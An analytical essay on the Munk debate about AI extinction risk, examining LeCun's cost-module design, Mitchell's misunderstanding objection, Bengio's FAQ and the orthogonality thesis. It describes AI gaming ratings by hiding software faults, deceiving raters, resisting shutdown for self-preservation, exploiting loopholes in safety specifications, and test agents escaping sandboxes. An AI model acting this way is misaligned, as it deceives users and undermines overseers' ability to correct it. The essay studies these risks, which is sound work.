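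LeCun's paper suggests, among other things, giving the machine drives for its own benefit, such as hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes thought all three would work against human control. A machine that dislikes a low battery, and suspects that people may not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply. A curious machine has a reason to avoid owners who might leave it with nothing interesting to do. Removing these drives could be difficult, because a machine may need curiosity to learn at all. It also would not be enough, because even a machine that wants to design a better solar cell has reasons to stay switched on and gather resources.

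LeCun also suggested social drives, such as enjoying human company and finding people's pain unpleasant. He did not explain how to code them, so Byrnes had to guess. In Byrnes's version, people watch video from the robot and rate each frame on questions like whether anyone nearby is experiencing joy. Engineers train a neural network to predict the ratings, freeze it, and install it in the cost module. Byrnes then imagined a machine that straps people to beds and gives them endless heroin, so that they deliriously thank it for keeping the drip running. The network could give this scene the highest ratings because it contains company, joy and praise, and nobody is in pain.

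His more general worry was that neural networks often produce strange outputs for inputs unlike their training examples. Here both the network that scores human happiness and the critic that predicts future scores would have to be accurate in unfamiliar situations. The planner would search a huge range of possible actions for the one with the best score, and such a search tends to find cases where the scores are wrong, so the machine could rate a bad action as an excellent one.

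A commenter objected that LeCun's cost module would receive the world model's processed description of events rather than raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce one of the problems, but it would create another, because the world model keeps learning and its internal descriptions would change, while the module reading them would have to stay fixed. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply by another researcher, proposed changes to the design.

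The heroin machine is a weaker part of the critique, since LeCun never proposed that training method, but the design does have a gap. His paper ends with a list of unsolved problems, including how to train the world model and how the configurator would work. The list omits the contents of the intrinsic cost, although he wrote that they determine "the nature of the agent’s behavior". Byrnes thought this problem probably had a solution, because people have something like an intrinsic cost and are sometimes kind, but he wanted researchers to find it before they built the rest.

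LeCun does not seem to have answered the post directly, but he did recognise the problem in general terms. *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* records a 2023 conversation with Andrew Ng, another well-known AI researcher, in which LeCun said that with such systems the problem becomes designing objectives that align with human values. His usual reply to people who thought this might be very hard was that it was too early to tell. Until somebody had a "semi credible design" for human-level AI, he wrote, "we are discussing the sex of angels". But he had offered the audience a design as a reason not to worry, and that reassurance was also premature if it was too early to criticise the design's safety.

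### Where LeCun and Mitchell disagreed

LeCun and Mitchell disagreed about how near powerful AI was. Mitchell treated superintelligence as too remote to take seriously. LeCun was working towards human-level AI. While still at Meta, he said it might be five to ten years away, according to Digital Watch's report of a public talk, *Steering the future of AI*.

Mitchell and LeCun disagreed more deeply about where a machine's goals come from. Mitchell doubted that engineers could insert a goal into a generally intelligent machine, but LeCun's design depends on their doing so. LeCun defined common sense as a collection of models of what is likely, plausible or impossible. He put it in the world model and put the machine's drives in the cost module. The world model could predict that wiping out humanity would end carbon emissions and that people would be horrified. Neither prediction would affect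 the machine's choice unless the cost module gave it weight.

LeCun's position is very close to the orthogonality thesis, which Mitchell rejected. Engineers could connect the same world model to a different cost module and get an equally intelligent machine with different aims. LeCun's argument that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate people also supports the thesis, because there is no obvious reason for intelligence to bring a desire to protect them either.

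So LeCun's plan fits badly with the misunderstanding objection. If a superintelligence would avoid catastrophe just because it understood what people meant, it would not need hard-wired constraints. LeCun thought these constraints were essential and would be very hard to design. One could combine the two positions by saying that intelligence lets a machine understand a request and good design makes it do what people meant. But then intelligence alone is not enough, and people's safety depends on engineers getting the cost module right.

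Mitchell could answer that LeCun's machine does not exist, so it cannot prove that general intelligence and goals are separable. They are separable in simple machines, such as a car's navigation system, which uses the same map to reach any address. She conjectured that this stops being possible once a machine understands the world as broadly as a person does, while LeCun expected it to remain possible.

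### The forecast and LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun also told Griffiths his bet was that "within five years" autoregressive language models, which generate text one word after another, would disappear. Systems that were easier to control, and could perhaps reason and plan, would replace them.

The five years run until the middle of 2028, so LeCun has not yet lost the bet. But by December 2026, language models were far more capable and more widely used than when he made it, and nothing had begun to replace them. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to pursue the alternative. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) put the funding of his new company, AMI Labs, at $1.03 billion and called the venture a "contrarian" bet, which suggests that the industry was not abandoning language models.

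LeCun still considers language models a dead end, Dina reported from a July conference in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). In October he told an audience in Seoul that they were very good at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that the next breakthrough would come from world models. He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has built a fully self-driving car, according to the Chinese news report *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (IT之家, 2026).

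LeCun's safety argument depends on his forecast that language models will never reach superhuman ability, because objective-driven AI was the only kind of powerful AI he had offered a reason to trust. If companies do reach superhuman ability by improving language models, his design will not protect anybody, and by his own account the machines will be unsafe. The forecast is harder to rely on than it was in 2023 because language models have since succeeded at mathematics and programming.

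LeCun was no more worried in 2026. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, interviewed him after a series of incidents in which AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' computers. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which engineers can run a program without letting it affect anything outside. He may be right about how the agents got out, but his own plan included sandboxes. He had told Griffiths that developers would keep early systems in one, where they could switch them off, and make them smarter step by step. The agents escaped when, in LeCun's opinion, AI was still well short of human intelligence.

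## How did Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio reply?

Mitchell gave the last of the four opening statements, so Tegmark and Bengio could answer her only in three-minute rebuttals, the open discussion and their closing remarks. They spent much of that time on regulation, timelines and LeCun's plans for safe machines. Some of their best material against the misunderstanding objection came before she raised it, in their opening statements and their interviews with Griffiths.

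### Extinction as a by-product

Tegmark said in his opening that people have wiped out other species without intending to, because human goals conflicted with the animals' survival. In his interview with Griffiths for The Hub, he had given the example of people who chopped down the rainforest to make more money and, "more as a by-product", drove some of the species living there to extinction.

The loggers in this story may know that a frog species lives only in one valley and that felling the trees will wipe it out, and fell them anyway because they want the timber. The example shows that a stronger party can destroy a weaker one while pursuing an ordinary aim, without malice or misunderstanding.

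But the frogs did not build or instruct the loggers, and Mitchell was talking about a machine that people had made to help them. Tegmark's comparison shows what could happen once such a machine had goals that differed from people's, but it does not explain how the difference would arise. Tegmark had also argued more broadly that technology's "blast radius", the damage it can do when something goes wrong, keeps growing and that AI's could include everyone. In their commentary for the podcast MLST, Tim Scarfe and David Foster similarly complained that he had given no credible mechanism for this.

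Bengio came closer to explaining the difference. He told Griffiths that evolution had given people many mechanisms that work well for humanity, and that researchers would find it hard to decipher them all and build them into machines. Engineers might therefore reproduce people's intellectual abilities without the "guardrails". Mitchell conjectured that a machine could not gain general intelligence without something like them. Bengio gave a reason to expect that developers would try to build general intelligence without the guardrails, but he did not show that Mitchell was wrong.

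### Hitler and the mammoths

During the open discussion, Tegmark challenged the idea that intelligence is good in itself. He said it is a tool for good or bad ends, and that a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse. He thought it naive to assume that making AI smarter would make it care about people. He also mentioned mammoths, apparently meaning that human intelligence did them no good. Video Highlight does not name the speaker, and it garbles this last point.

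He may have been answering LeCun more than Mitchell. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?*, von Wendt (2023) summarised LeCun's position as the view that intelligence is generally beneficial. Von Wendt sided with Bengio and Tegmark, and posted his analysis on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people worry about AI risk.

Both examples are still relevant to Mitchell's unstated assumption that a machine that understands what people want will act on it. Hitler knew that his victims wanted to live. Prehistoric hunters could see that a mammoth was trying to get away, and understanding mammoths better would have made them better hunters.

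Mitchell had an answer to the Hitler example. She never claimed that every intelligent being is kind, and in 2021 she accepted that someone might raise a superintelligence badly, though she considered this a very distant risk. Hitler was also not trying to do what his victims asked. To apply the example to a machine built to assist people, Tegmark needed to explain why its training might leave it indifferent to them.

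### Intentions and self-preservation

Another speaker, almost certainly Bengio, said that programming a computer to do what people intend is an open problem. Mitchell could agree, but she attributed the problem to machines' lack of understanding, so she could expect it to shrink as they became more intelligent. Bengio needed to explain what part of the problem would remain once a machine understood people very well.

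His argument about self-preservation, an example of instrumental convergence, went further. He told Griffiths that a machine trying to survive and achieve its goal may need to control its environment, including people, and so might try to please or fool them.

To fool people, a machine needs a good idea of what they want and believe, so the danger in Bengio's scenario grows with the skill that Mitchell relied on for safety. But the scenario begins with a machine that already has a goal it will pursue against people's wishes. If its goal were to do what its owners wanted, and they wanted to switch it off, resisting them would defeat that goal. The argument explains why a small difference in goals could become dangerous, but not how the difference would arise.

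On stage, someone warned that claims about deceptive AI often turn out to depend on human prompts. Mitchell had made this point to Griffiths using a story about GPT-4. The New York Times had reported that the model hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and lied to the worker about why it needed help. Mitchell looked into the story and found that a person had guided GPT-4 throughout, suggested using a TaskRabbit worker and done all the typing. The model could not access the web. She was right to correct the story, but what GPT-4 could do unaided in 2023 is weak evidence of what a far more capable machine with a goal would do.

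### Dangers that need no misreading

Tegmark and Bengio argued that AI could be dangerous even without an accident, because people might misuse it deliberately. Tegmark reminded the audience of mass shootings in the United States, where some people try to kill as many others as they can. If one of them had a superintelligent machine that always obeyed its owner, the machine would be dangerous because it understood the request perfectly. In his interview, Bengio told Griffiths that "the most important thing" was that once many people had access to AI smarter than humans, somebody would almost certainly give it instructions that led to catastrophe, through malice or a mistaken idea of how it worked. He said people could disagree about the details of how this might unfold.

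The remaining danger Tegmark described, that people hand over control because machines outcompete them, does not require malice either. A company with an AI chief executive could drive out rivals that kept human managers, even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked. Tegmark told Griffiths that people would also become economically useless, because the machines would not need them for anything.

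The con side replied that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their agency, and that it was not clear companies using AI would always do better. The pro side answered that earlier machines had left people something to do. When engines became stronger than human muscles, people moved to work that used their brains. A machine that was better at both would leave them no other work to move to. This is reasonable, but it depends on machines surpassing people at nearly everything, which Mitchell did not expect in the foreseeable future.

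Bengio put deliberate misuse and accidental loss of control into one formula two days after the debate. Bengio (2023), in *FAQ on catastrophic AI risks*, asked readers to estimate the probability of four statements, all on the assumption that governments introduce no relevant new regulation:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
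- B: if so, somebody will deliberately tell it to do something catastrophic.
- C: if A is true, somebody will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- D: even if B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The bracketed term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming the two are independent.

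Suppose, for illustration, that A has a probability of 50%, B 50%, C 40% and D 80%. The risk is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 7%. If the misunderstanding objection were completely right and reduced C to zero, the risk would still be 5%. For someone who gives B, deliberate misuse, only 5%, the same change would cut the risk from 4.3% to 0.5%. Mitchell's objection therefore matters much more to the motion if misuse is unlikely, and she and Bengio also disagreed about how likely it is.

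### A danger described as a mistake

Bengio sometimes described the danger in a way that fit Mitchell's objection. When Griffiths asked why AI systems would want to harm people, Bengio said that it was very hard to get a machine to follow people's intentions. "We can write something, but there’s going to be a mismatch," he said. He added that the mismatch could grow and lead to actions "that maybe the AI doesn’t realize is really bad for us".

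"Mismatch" can refer to a machine that has learned the wrong goal, but an AI that does not realise it is harming people has failed to understand something. If it is also smarter than people in every respect, Mitchell could ask how it missed what any competent adult would have noticed. Bengio could answer that even a brilliant system may fail to foresee some effects of its actions, as Bitcoin's creators perhaps did. But that would be an error about the world rather than a misreading of a request.

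He conflated the same ideas on stage. He said that getting computers to do what people intend was an open problem, then added that it was hard to express intentions clearly enough for a computer to understand them. An audience member who had just heard Mitchell's example about climate change could easily conclude that the debaters disagreed about whether a superintelligence would understand plain English, and Mitchell had the better case on that question.

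Bengio was fairly new to writing about the subject, which may help explain the mixture. A commenter on Von Wendt's post, evidently Bengio, corrected a claim about his views and added that he had been reading a few AI safety papers for about a decade but had only recently begun to write about the subject. Bengio had told Griffiths that he had been thinking the problem through for only a few months, because of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

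### The missed reply

The most direct answer to Mitchell is that a machine could understand a request perfectly and still not care about carrying it out as meant. Video Highlight does not record either Tegmark or Bengio saying this outright. The closest remark it records is Tegmark's, that it is naive to expect smarter AI to care about people. Tegmark thereby rejects the link between intelligence and concern, but he does not grant that the machine would understand the request. Video Highlight is a condensed, machine-made summary, so one of them could have made the full point in passing without it being recorded there.

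One LessWrong commenter, discussing the debate under Von Wendt's post, thought Tegmark and Bengio had missed a chance to answer Mitchell's claim that a superintelligent AI would obviously not misinterpret people's goals. The commenter wrote that they could have pointed out that it would understand those goals, "just not care about them". Von Wendt agreed, and argued that in such cases the people who choose the goal or the training have made the mistake. He suggested that the pro side should have introduced the orthogonality thesis and instrumental goals at the start, then returned to them whenever Mitchell or LeCun said that a superintelligence would have no reason to do harm. In his post on the debate, Byrnes also distinguished knowing what people value from being motivated by it.

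Another commenter replied to Von Wendt that nobody had proved the machine would not care. That is correct, so the missing reply would not have shown that a catastrophe was likely. It would have shown only that Mitchell's conclusion does not follow from a machine's intelligence alone. But she had called the opposing view a fallacy, so it would have been worthwhile to show that that view was at least coherent.

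In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, Tegmark had already treated getting a machine to learn people's goals and getting it to adopt them as separate problems. Stuart Russell had also used the orthogonality thesis to argue against Mitchell in 2021. Tegmark does not seem to have published a written answer to Mitchell's objection after the Toronto debate. He later publicly debated the policy writer Dean Ball about whether to ban superintelligence, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* carries that debate in full.

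### Bengio's answer two days later

Bengio gave the missing reply in his FAQ, published on 24 June, which he wrote as a dialogue with a sceptic who sees no need to worry. In the eighth question, the sceptic says that a superhuman AI told not to harm humanity should be able to understand people, their needs and their values, so the alignment problem is "a non-problem". This is very close to Mitchell's argument. Bengio answered that even if the AI understands what people want, "this doesn’t mean that it will do what we want it to do".

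In the next sentence, however, he withdrew his concession about understanding, saying that a fundamental issue is the difficulty of making sure AI systems understand human intentions and moral values. He may have meant that it is hard to make a machine treat those intentions as its own, since he later wrote of a gap between what people ask and what the machine "understands it should do". But a reader who agreed with Mitchell would still find the claim she had objected to.

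His examples are better than that sentence. He mentioned that societies use legal systems to try to make companies serve the public, and that companies keep finding loopholes. He also borrowed Russell's example of fossil fuel companies that deceived the public for decades in pursuit of profit. Bengio had used the comparison on stage to argue that governments must step in when companies' aims differ from society's needs. It could also have served as his answer to Mitchell, because an oil company's executives can know exactly what the public wants, and even use that knowledge to mislead people, while the company keeps pursuing profit.

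He also gave a technical example. Developers train chatbots by having people rate their answers, then adjusting the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. This rewards answers that please and convince the raters, which may not be true. Understanding the raters better could help a system tell the truth in a way they appreciate, but it could also help it fool them.

The FAQ also covers Mitchell's deeper claim that goals and intelligence are too closely connected for engineers to choose them separately. Bengio accepted that people cannot easily swap out a goal such as compassion. But he replied that a minority of people ignore it, that people readily take on new goals when they join a company or go into politics, and that AI researchers routinely change the goals of learning machines. The last point is weaker than it seems, because his example was a program whose only goal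 was to win at the board game Go, while Mitchell's conjecture was about machines with general intelligence. Bengio's point that some people ignore compassion is more relevant, because it shows that even growing up among other people does not reliably produce the values she was counting on.

Bengio also replied to Mitchell's claim that a machine without common sense would not be superintelligent. He argued that a system could threaten people without being better than them at everything. One that mastered language but not robotics might manipulate people or pay them to act for it, and criminals might do the work without knowing that an AI was paying them. He observed that a virus, the least intelligent entity there is, could destroy humanity. If he is right, a machine that is not superintelligent by Mitchell's definition could still be dangerous.

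### The letter and the spirit

A year later, Bengio (2024) explained more clearly how a machine could understand an instruction and still defeat its purpose. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, an essay published on 9 July 2024, he imagined an AI with a main goal, G, that it must achieve without violating a safety specification, S. People would probably write S in ordinary language. S would only approximate what they want, because they could not list everything they consider unacceptable.

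If the AI can easily achieve G while satisfying every reasonable interpretation of S, there is no problem. Otherwise, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it is likely to find a reading of S that follows "the letter but not the spirit" of the instructions. Bengio compared this to a team of lawyers looking for legal ways to increase a company's profits. A superintelligence would be better at this than the best legal team, and society might not get many chances to close the loopholes it found.

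Suppose a company tells an AI to double its profits without deceiving its customers. The AI can do both if the company has a popular new product to sell. Otherwise, it may write a contract that discloses every charge on page 40, where customers are unlikely to see them, because this technically isn't deception. A lawyer who drafts such a contract understands the purpose of the rule against deception, and uses that understanding to mislead customers without technically breaking the rule.

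The comparison suits Bengio's purpose much better than the example of an AI that does not realise it is causing harm, because finding loopholes takes intelligence. Mitchell could still object that a machine with good sense would follow the spirit of S without being told to. The machine could certainly work out that spirit, but whether it acted accordingly would depend on what its training had led it to pursue. Bengio pointed out that engineers do not directly design what a system pursues. They design how it learns, and what it learns is so complex and opaque that they struggle to rule out hidden intentions.

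The essay also describes a simpler way a machine could get a dangerous goal, without misunderstanding its makers. Bengio wrote that a small minority of people might welcome AI overlords, perhaps because they value intelligence above humanity, and might deliberately give a machine a strong goal of self-preservation.

### AI without goals

Bengio's later work aims to avoid the problem by building machines that understand without pursuing goals. In the FAQ he had already said he was quite confident that researchers could build safe superhuman "oracles", question-answering systems with no goals of their own. In FAR.AI's *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a recorded talk, he described AI agents as the danger and proposed starting with non-agentic AI, an approach he calls "scientist AI". According to Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*, this means training a system to make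 honest predictions, like those of scientific laws, instead of imitating human behavior.

In the same session, Bengio said that current AI systems were showing self-preservation behavior, which he had presented in 2023 mainly as a prediction. Another participant, the computer scientist Yejin Choi, suggested that safety might require smarter and more discerning systems rather than more constrained ones. Her suggestion partly resembles Mitchell's hope that better understanding would make machines safer.

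Scientist AI depends on separating intelligence from goals, which Mitchell doubted was possible. Such a system might predict that people would hate a certain plan, but it would not want to carry out the plan or prevent it. If general intelligence cannot exist without goals and values, as she conjectured, nobody will be able to build a superhuman version. If somebody does, it will understand what people want and not care, but it will be harmless as long as it only answers questions. Bengio had admitted in the FAQ that it might not stay limited to this, because a programmer could write a simple "wrapper" that repeatedly asks it how to reach some goal and then acts on the answers. By June 2023, somebody had already done this to ChatGPT with a program called Auto-GPT.

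## Would a machine that understands a request carry it out as meant?

Mitchell's conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that a system which understands a request will carry it out as the person meant it. To test this assumption, it helps to separate a machine's beliefs, including its beliefs about what people want, from the rule it uses to choose what to do. More intelligence should make the beliefs more accurate, but it is much less clear that it would change the rule.

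### Fixing a fault or hiding it

Suppose a company uses customer ratings to train an AI system to repair software. A customer asks the system to fix a program that keeps losing records. The system can find and repair the cause, which is slow and forces the customer to change some habits. It can also suppress the error messages, so that the program seems to work perfectly while still losing records.

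| Action | True value to the customer | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the fault | 10 | 6 |
| Make it look fixed | 2 | 9 |

Suppose also that the system has learned in training to choose whichever action will earn the highest rating. It predicts all four numbers correctly and hides the fault, because hiding it will earn a rating of 9 and fixing it will earn only 6. A second system has exactly the same beliefs but chooses the action with the highest true value, so it fixes the fault. If R(a) is the rating an action *a* will earn and V(a) is its true value, the first system maximises the expected value of R(a) and the second maximises the expected value of V(a).

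The first system knows that the customer wants a program that keeps its records, and it could explain why its repair is a sham. Better understanding would not help, because its beliefs about the case are already correct, and could even do harm. A less perceptive version might underestimate how convincing the disguise would be and expect it to earn only 5. That version would fix the fault instead, since doing so earns 6.

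One such case is enough to show that understanding a request does not guarantee carrying it out as meant. Mitchell's conclusion could still be true if something else made the machine's understanding govern its choices. The example does not show what training on ratings would produce, because it assumes a rule. The company could also improve the ratings by collecting them a month later, when the customer had noticed the missing records, and the two systems might then behave alike.

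### The genie and its makers

The misunderstanding objection and this reply to it predate the Toronto debate by at least ten years. In 2013 Rob Bensinger published the essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Bensinger was a writer associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He was answering Richard Loosemore, whose phrase "dumb superintelligence" Mitchell later used on stage.

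Bensinger imagined someone who asks a superintelligence to fulfil their values and ends up among ruins. The person reasons that this disaster cannot have happened, because a superintelligence would be smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody made it hateful. The person overlooks the possibility that the machine understood the wish but was indifferent to what they meant by it.

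Bensinger argues that the obvious remedy, telling the machine to do what people mean, has a timing problem. Programmers have to give a machine its goal at the start, when neither they nor the machine understands human values well. The machine may later understand those values perfectly and recognize its programmers' mistake. But it will use the goal they gave it to decide whether the mistake is worth correcting, and its understanding will come too late to help them write a better goal.

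In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) takes the essay's title to describe a machine that cares too much about the goal its makers wrote and pursues it exactly, against their intentions. The title could also suggest a machine that is indifferent to orders. Barnett reproduces an analogy from MIRI's research agenda, in which people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent. Natural selection does not intend anything, so the comparison with a programmer is loose, but it shows that understanding where a desire came from need not change it.

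### The orthogonality thesis

Bensinger's reply is a special case of the orthogonality thesis, which Mitchell rejected. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom meant that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He allowed a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

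Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. These skills are useful for almost any purpose, just as knowing chemistry helps both a pharmacist and a poisoner.

One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is right and be moved to act by that knowledge. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire. If he was correct, the objection fails. Bostrom argued that the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring such beliefs. Its mind might also be so alien that it contained nothing much like human beliefs and desires.

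Bostrom illustrated the difference between intelligence and good sense with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and Bostrom did not dispute it. But the man could still be excellent at planning, and would presumably use that skill to schedule unavoidable pain for Tuesdays.

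### Knowing a norm and being moved by it

In his post on the debate, Byrnes made a similar distinction within common sense, which includes both facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and norms, such as that it is bad to murder a friend and take his belongings. Knowing a norm is also different from being moved by it. Byrnes gave the example of high-functioning sociopaths, who know what other people consider wrong but do not feel bound by those norms.

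A good housekeeper knows the facts, knows the norms and cares about them. Mitchell's argument about intelligence implies that a machine would know the facts and the norms, but her conclusion also requires the machine to care about them.

Mitchell expected all three together because she saw human intelligence as closely integrated. In her 2021 paper, she supported this with research on embodied cognition, the theory that thought depends on the body, perception and emotion. Neuroscientists have found rich connections between the brain structures that control thinking and those that control sensing and movement. Psychologists and linguists have found that many abstract concepts rest on physical ones, which shows up in everyday metaphors.

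This is decent evidence against a thinking machine with no drives or emotions, but much weaker evidence against one whose drives differ from ours. A sociopath has a body, strong desires and a sense of self, but little concern for other people. Mitchell could reply that sociopaths are rare, and that most people who grow up in a society come to care about others. That is true of humans, but a machine might have nothing similar to a human brain. Her paper lists questions that "remain open", including how far the different parts of human cognition can be disentangled.

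### Insight into one's own goals

Mitchell told the Toronto audience that intelligence includes insight into one's own goals. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) had developed a version of this idea in much more detail in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They examined an argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They thought both premises were true, but each in a different sense of "intelligence".

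They argued that the first premise concerns general intelligence, the kind people have but more of it, while the second concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one is given. People can ask whether a goal is worth pursuing and sometimes give it up, so a machine that surpassed them in general intelligence should be able to do the same.

Müller and Cannon imagined a vastly improved program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI suppose it might realise that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon asked why it would not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They wrote that if it can think so broadly about means, it seems "arbitrary" to say it cannot think about ends.

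The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agreed that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but asked what standard it would use to judge them. Suppose a machine whose goal is to maximise paper clips considers protecting ecosystems instead. While it is deciding, it still compares the two goals by the number of paper clips each would produce. Changing its goal would usually mean fewer paper clips, so it keeps its original goal.

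There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paper clip it finds unless the first machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offers it a mountain of 10¹⁷ paper clips if it agrees. The first machine changes its goal because doing so will leave more paper clips in existence.

Häggström's reply works best for a machine with one clear goal. People often reconsider their goals because they have several that conflict, or because they are unsure what they want. Häggström regarded this as a kind of human confusion, but training might leave a machine in a similar state. Reflection could then change what the machine pursues, for better or worse.

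Häggström also acknowledged that moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants, leaves part of the question unsettled. If moral realism is correct, and if understanding moral truths moves any intelligent agent to act on them, a superintelligence might reason its way to better goals, though not necessarily the ones its makers intended. Müller and Cannon themselves thought there were some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might accept them, although it might not need to harm anyone to bring extinction about.

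Mitchell can still define intelligence so that it includes judging one's goals by decent standards. No superintelligence would then wipe out humanity to fix the climate, because a machine that did so would not qualify as one. The definition also fits ordinary speech, as Flint observed of her usage in 2021. But it leaves open whether somebody could build a machine that fails the definition and is still better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. The software system that hides faults would be just as good at hiding them if it no longer counted as intelligent. The phrase "insight into one's goals" is also ambiguous, since that system may know that it pursues ratings and that its makers wanted repairs.

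### A machine that knows it can be wrong

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) accused AI researchers of replacing the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" with mere skill at achieving goals. He also offered an argument that does not depend on a special definition of intelligence or assume that machines will share human values.

Loosemore criticised a scenario in which a machine with the goal of maximising human happiness decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. The programmers protest that the plan must come from a design error. The machine knows that such errors happen, that its abstract concepts are vague, that its probability estimates may be wrong, and that limited computing power forces it to cut some of its reasoning short. Loosemore argued that a machine which knew all this and still dismissed the protest would be incoherent, and that nobody should expect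 an unstoppable superintelligence to contain such an obvious contradiction.

His argument is convincing for a machine that is trying to do what its programmers intended. Their horror is excellent evidence that it has misjudged their intention, so it ought to stop. But the system that maximises ratings can fully accept a customer's complaint that the program still loses records. Because it was trying to earn a high rating, the complaint shows, at most, that it did not hide the fault well enough.

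Loosemore also favoured "checking code", which would compare the machine's goals with what the programmers said they meant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had objected that a machine built to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why a machine that had to check with them before acting would rewire their brains before it had checked. He was right that a requirement to get permission first would rule this out, but only if the machine treats permission as a condition for acting rather than a score to increase. Understanding the word "permission" does not determine how the machine treats it.

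He proposed building minds that balance a great many weak constraints at once instead of maximising a single formula. He pointed out that about seven billion such minds already existed, in people, while there were no working examples of the rigid logical machine his opponents described. That is a good reason not to assume that every advanced AI will be a relentless maximiser. But people can also understand exactly what others want and use that knowledge to cheat them, as many swindlers do.

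### Learning to follow instructions

The best case for Mitchell's conclusion comes from how developers now make AI systems. They can start with a system that already understands ordinary language, give it instructions, and reinforce the behavior that fits what people meant, without having to write out human values in advance. If this works, the system's understanding of intent helps determine what it does, and step five of Mitchell's argument is true of that system because its developers trained it that way.

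This possibility also weakens Bensinger's argument about the order of events. Barnett suggested that MIRI's researchers had expected machines to understand language only just before they became superintelligent, too late for that understanding to be used in setting the machines' goals. GPT-4 understood language well in 2023, when it was far from superintelligent. Developers could ask such a model whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers to help specify a more powerful system's goals.

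Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict "what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". He thought the hard part was shaping what the machine prefers. Another critic of Barnett's view pointed out that a machine could also phone a random person and ask what is good, which plainly would not solve the problem. Someone answered that a language model built into the machine would be more like an adviser who could follow all its thoughts. Others asked how Yudkowsky's side could know that GPT-4 predicted human preferences without having them.

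This last question is good, and it applies equally to people who are confident that a model does share human preferences. Good behavior alone doesn't answer it because, as Bengio pointed out, training on ratings can reward a system merely for pleasing and convincing people.

A system might not need perfect motives to be safe. According to the essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, developers should try to build a machine that follows instructions in safe ways, rather than one whose long-term goals they would be happy to see it pursue with extreme force. The first aim tolerates more error. A repair system that slightly preferred high ratings but was firmly averse to deceiving customers would be imperfect but still quite safe to use.

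Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people would find it hard to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, whether or not it wanted to obey. Ants that could give orders to people would have no way to ask for a vaccine or a fair trial. People might likewise be unable to say what they wanted from a machine whose options they could not grasp.

### Possible and probable

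The orthogonality thesis shows at most that a brilliant, indifferent machine could exist. Bostrom himself noted that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that other writers have moved from this claim to the much stronger one that hostile AI is likely, and so may have exaggerated the danger.

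Several commenters on Von Wendt's LessWrong post about the Munk Debate made the same complaint. One accepted the thesis but noted that it would also be true if making AI safe turned out to be easy. Another objected to the common argument that because most possible minds would not care about people, the first superintelligence probably won't either. This would be reasonable if developers picked a mind at random, but they choose the training data, test the results and sell the product to customers who want it to be helpful.

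Von Wendt replied that good intentions do not make a goal easy to reach, just as a crew that wants to land on Mars cannot simply point a rocket at the planet and launch. He also quoted Stuart Russell's warning that a machine may push anything its makers forgot to mention to an extreme value. These points give a reason to expect some errors, but not a way to calculate how often they would be catastrophic.

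Neither side could win this part of the debate by logic. Tegmark and Bengio needed to show more than that a machine could conceivably understand a request and be indifferent to what was meant, because an asteroid strike next week is conceivable too. Mitchell needed to show that such indifference was very unlikely, but she had argued only that it was incompatible with real intelligence.

### Who would give it power?

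Mitchell's second answer was that it would make no sense to give unchecked power to a machine that misread simple requests. This is reasonable advice, but predicting that people won't do it requires assuming that they will act sensibly.

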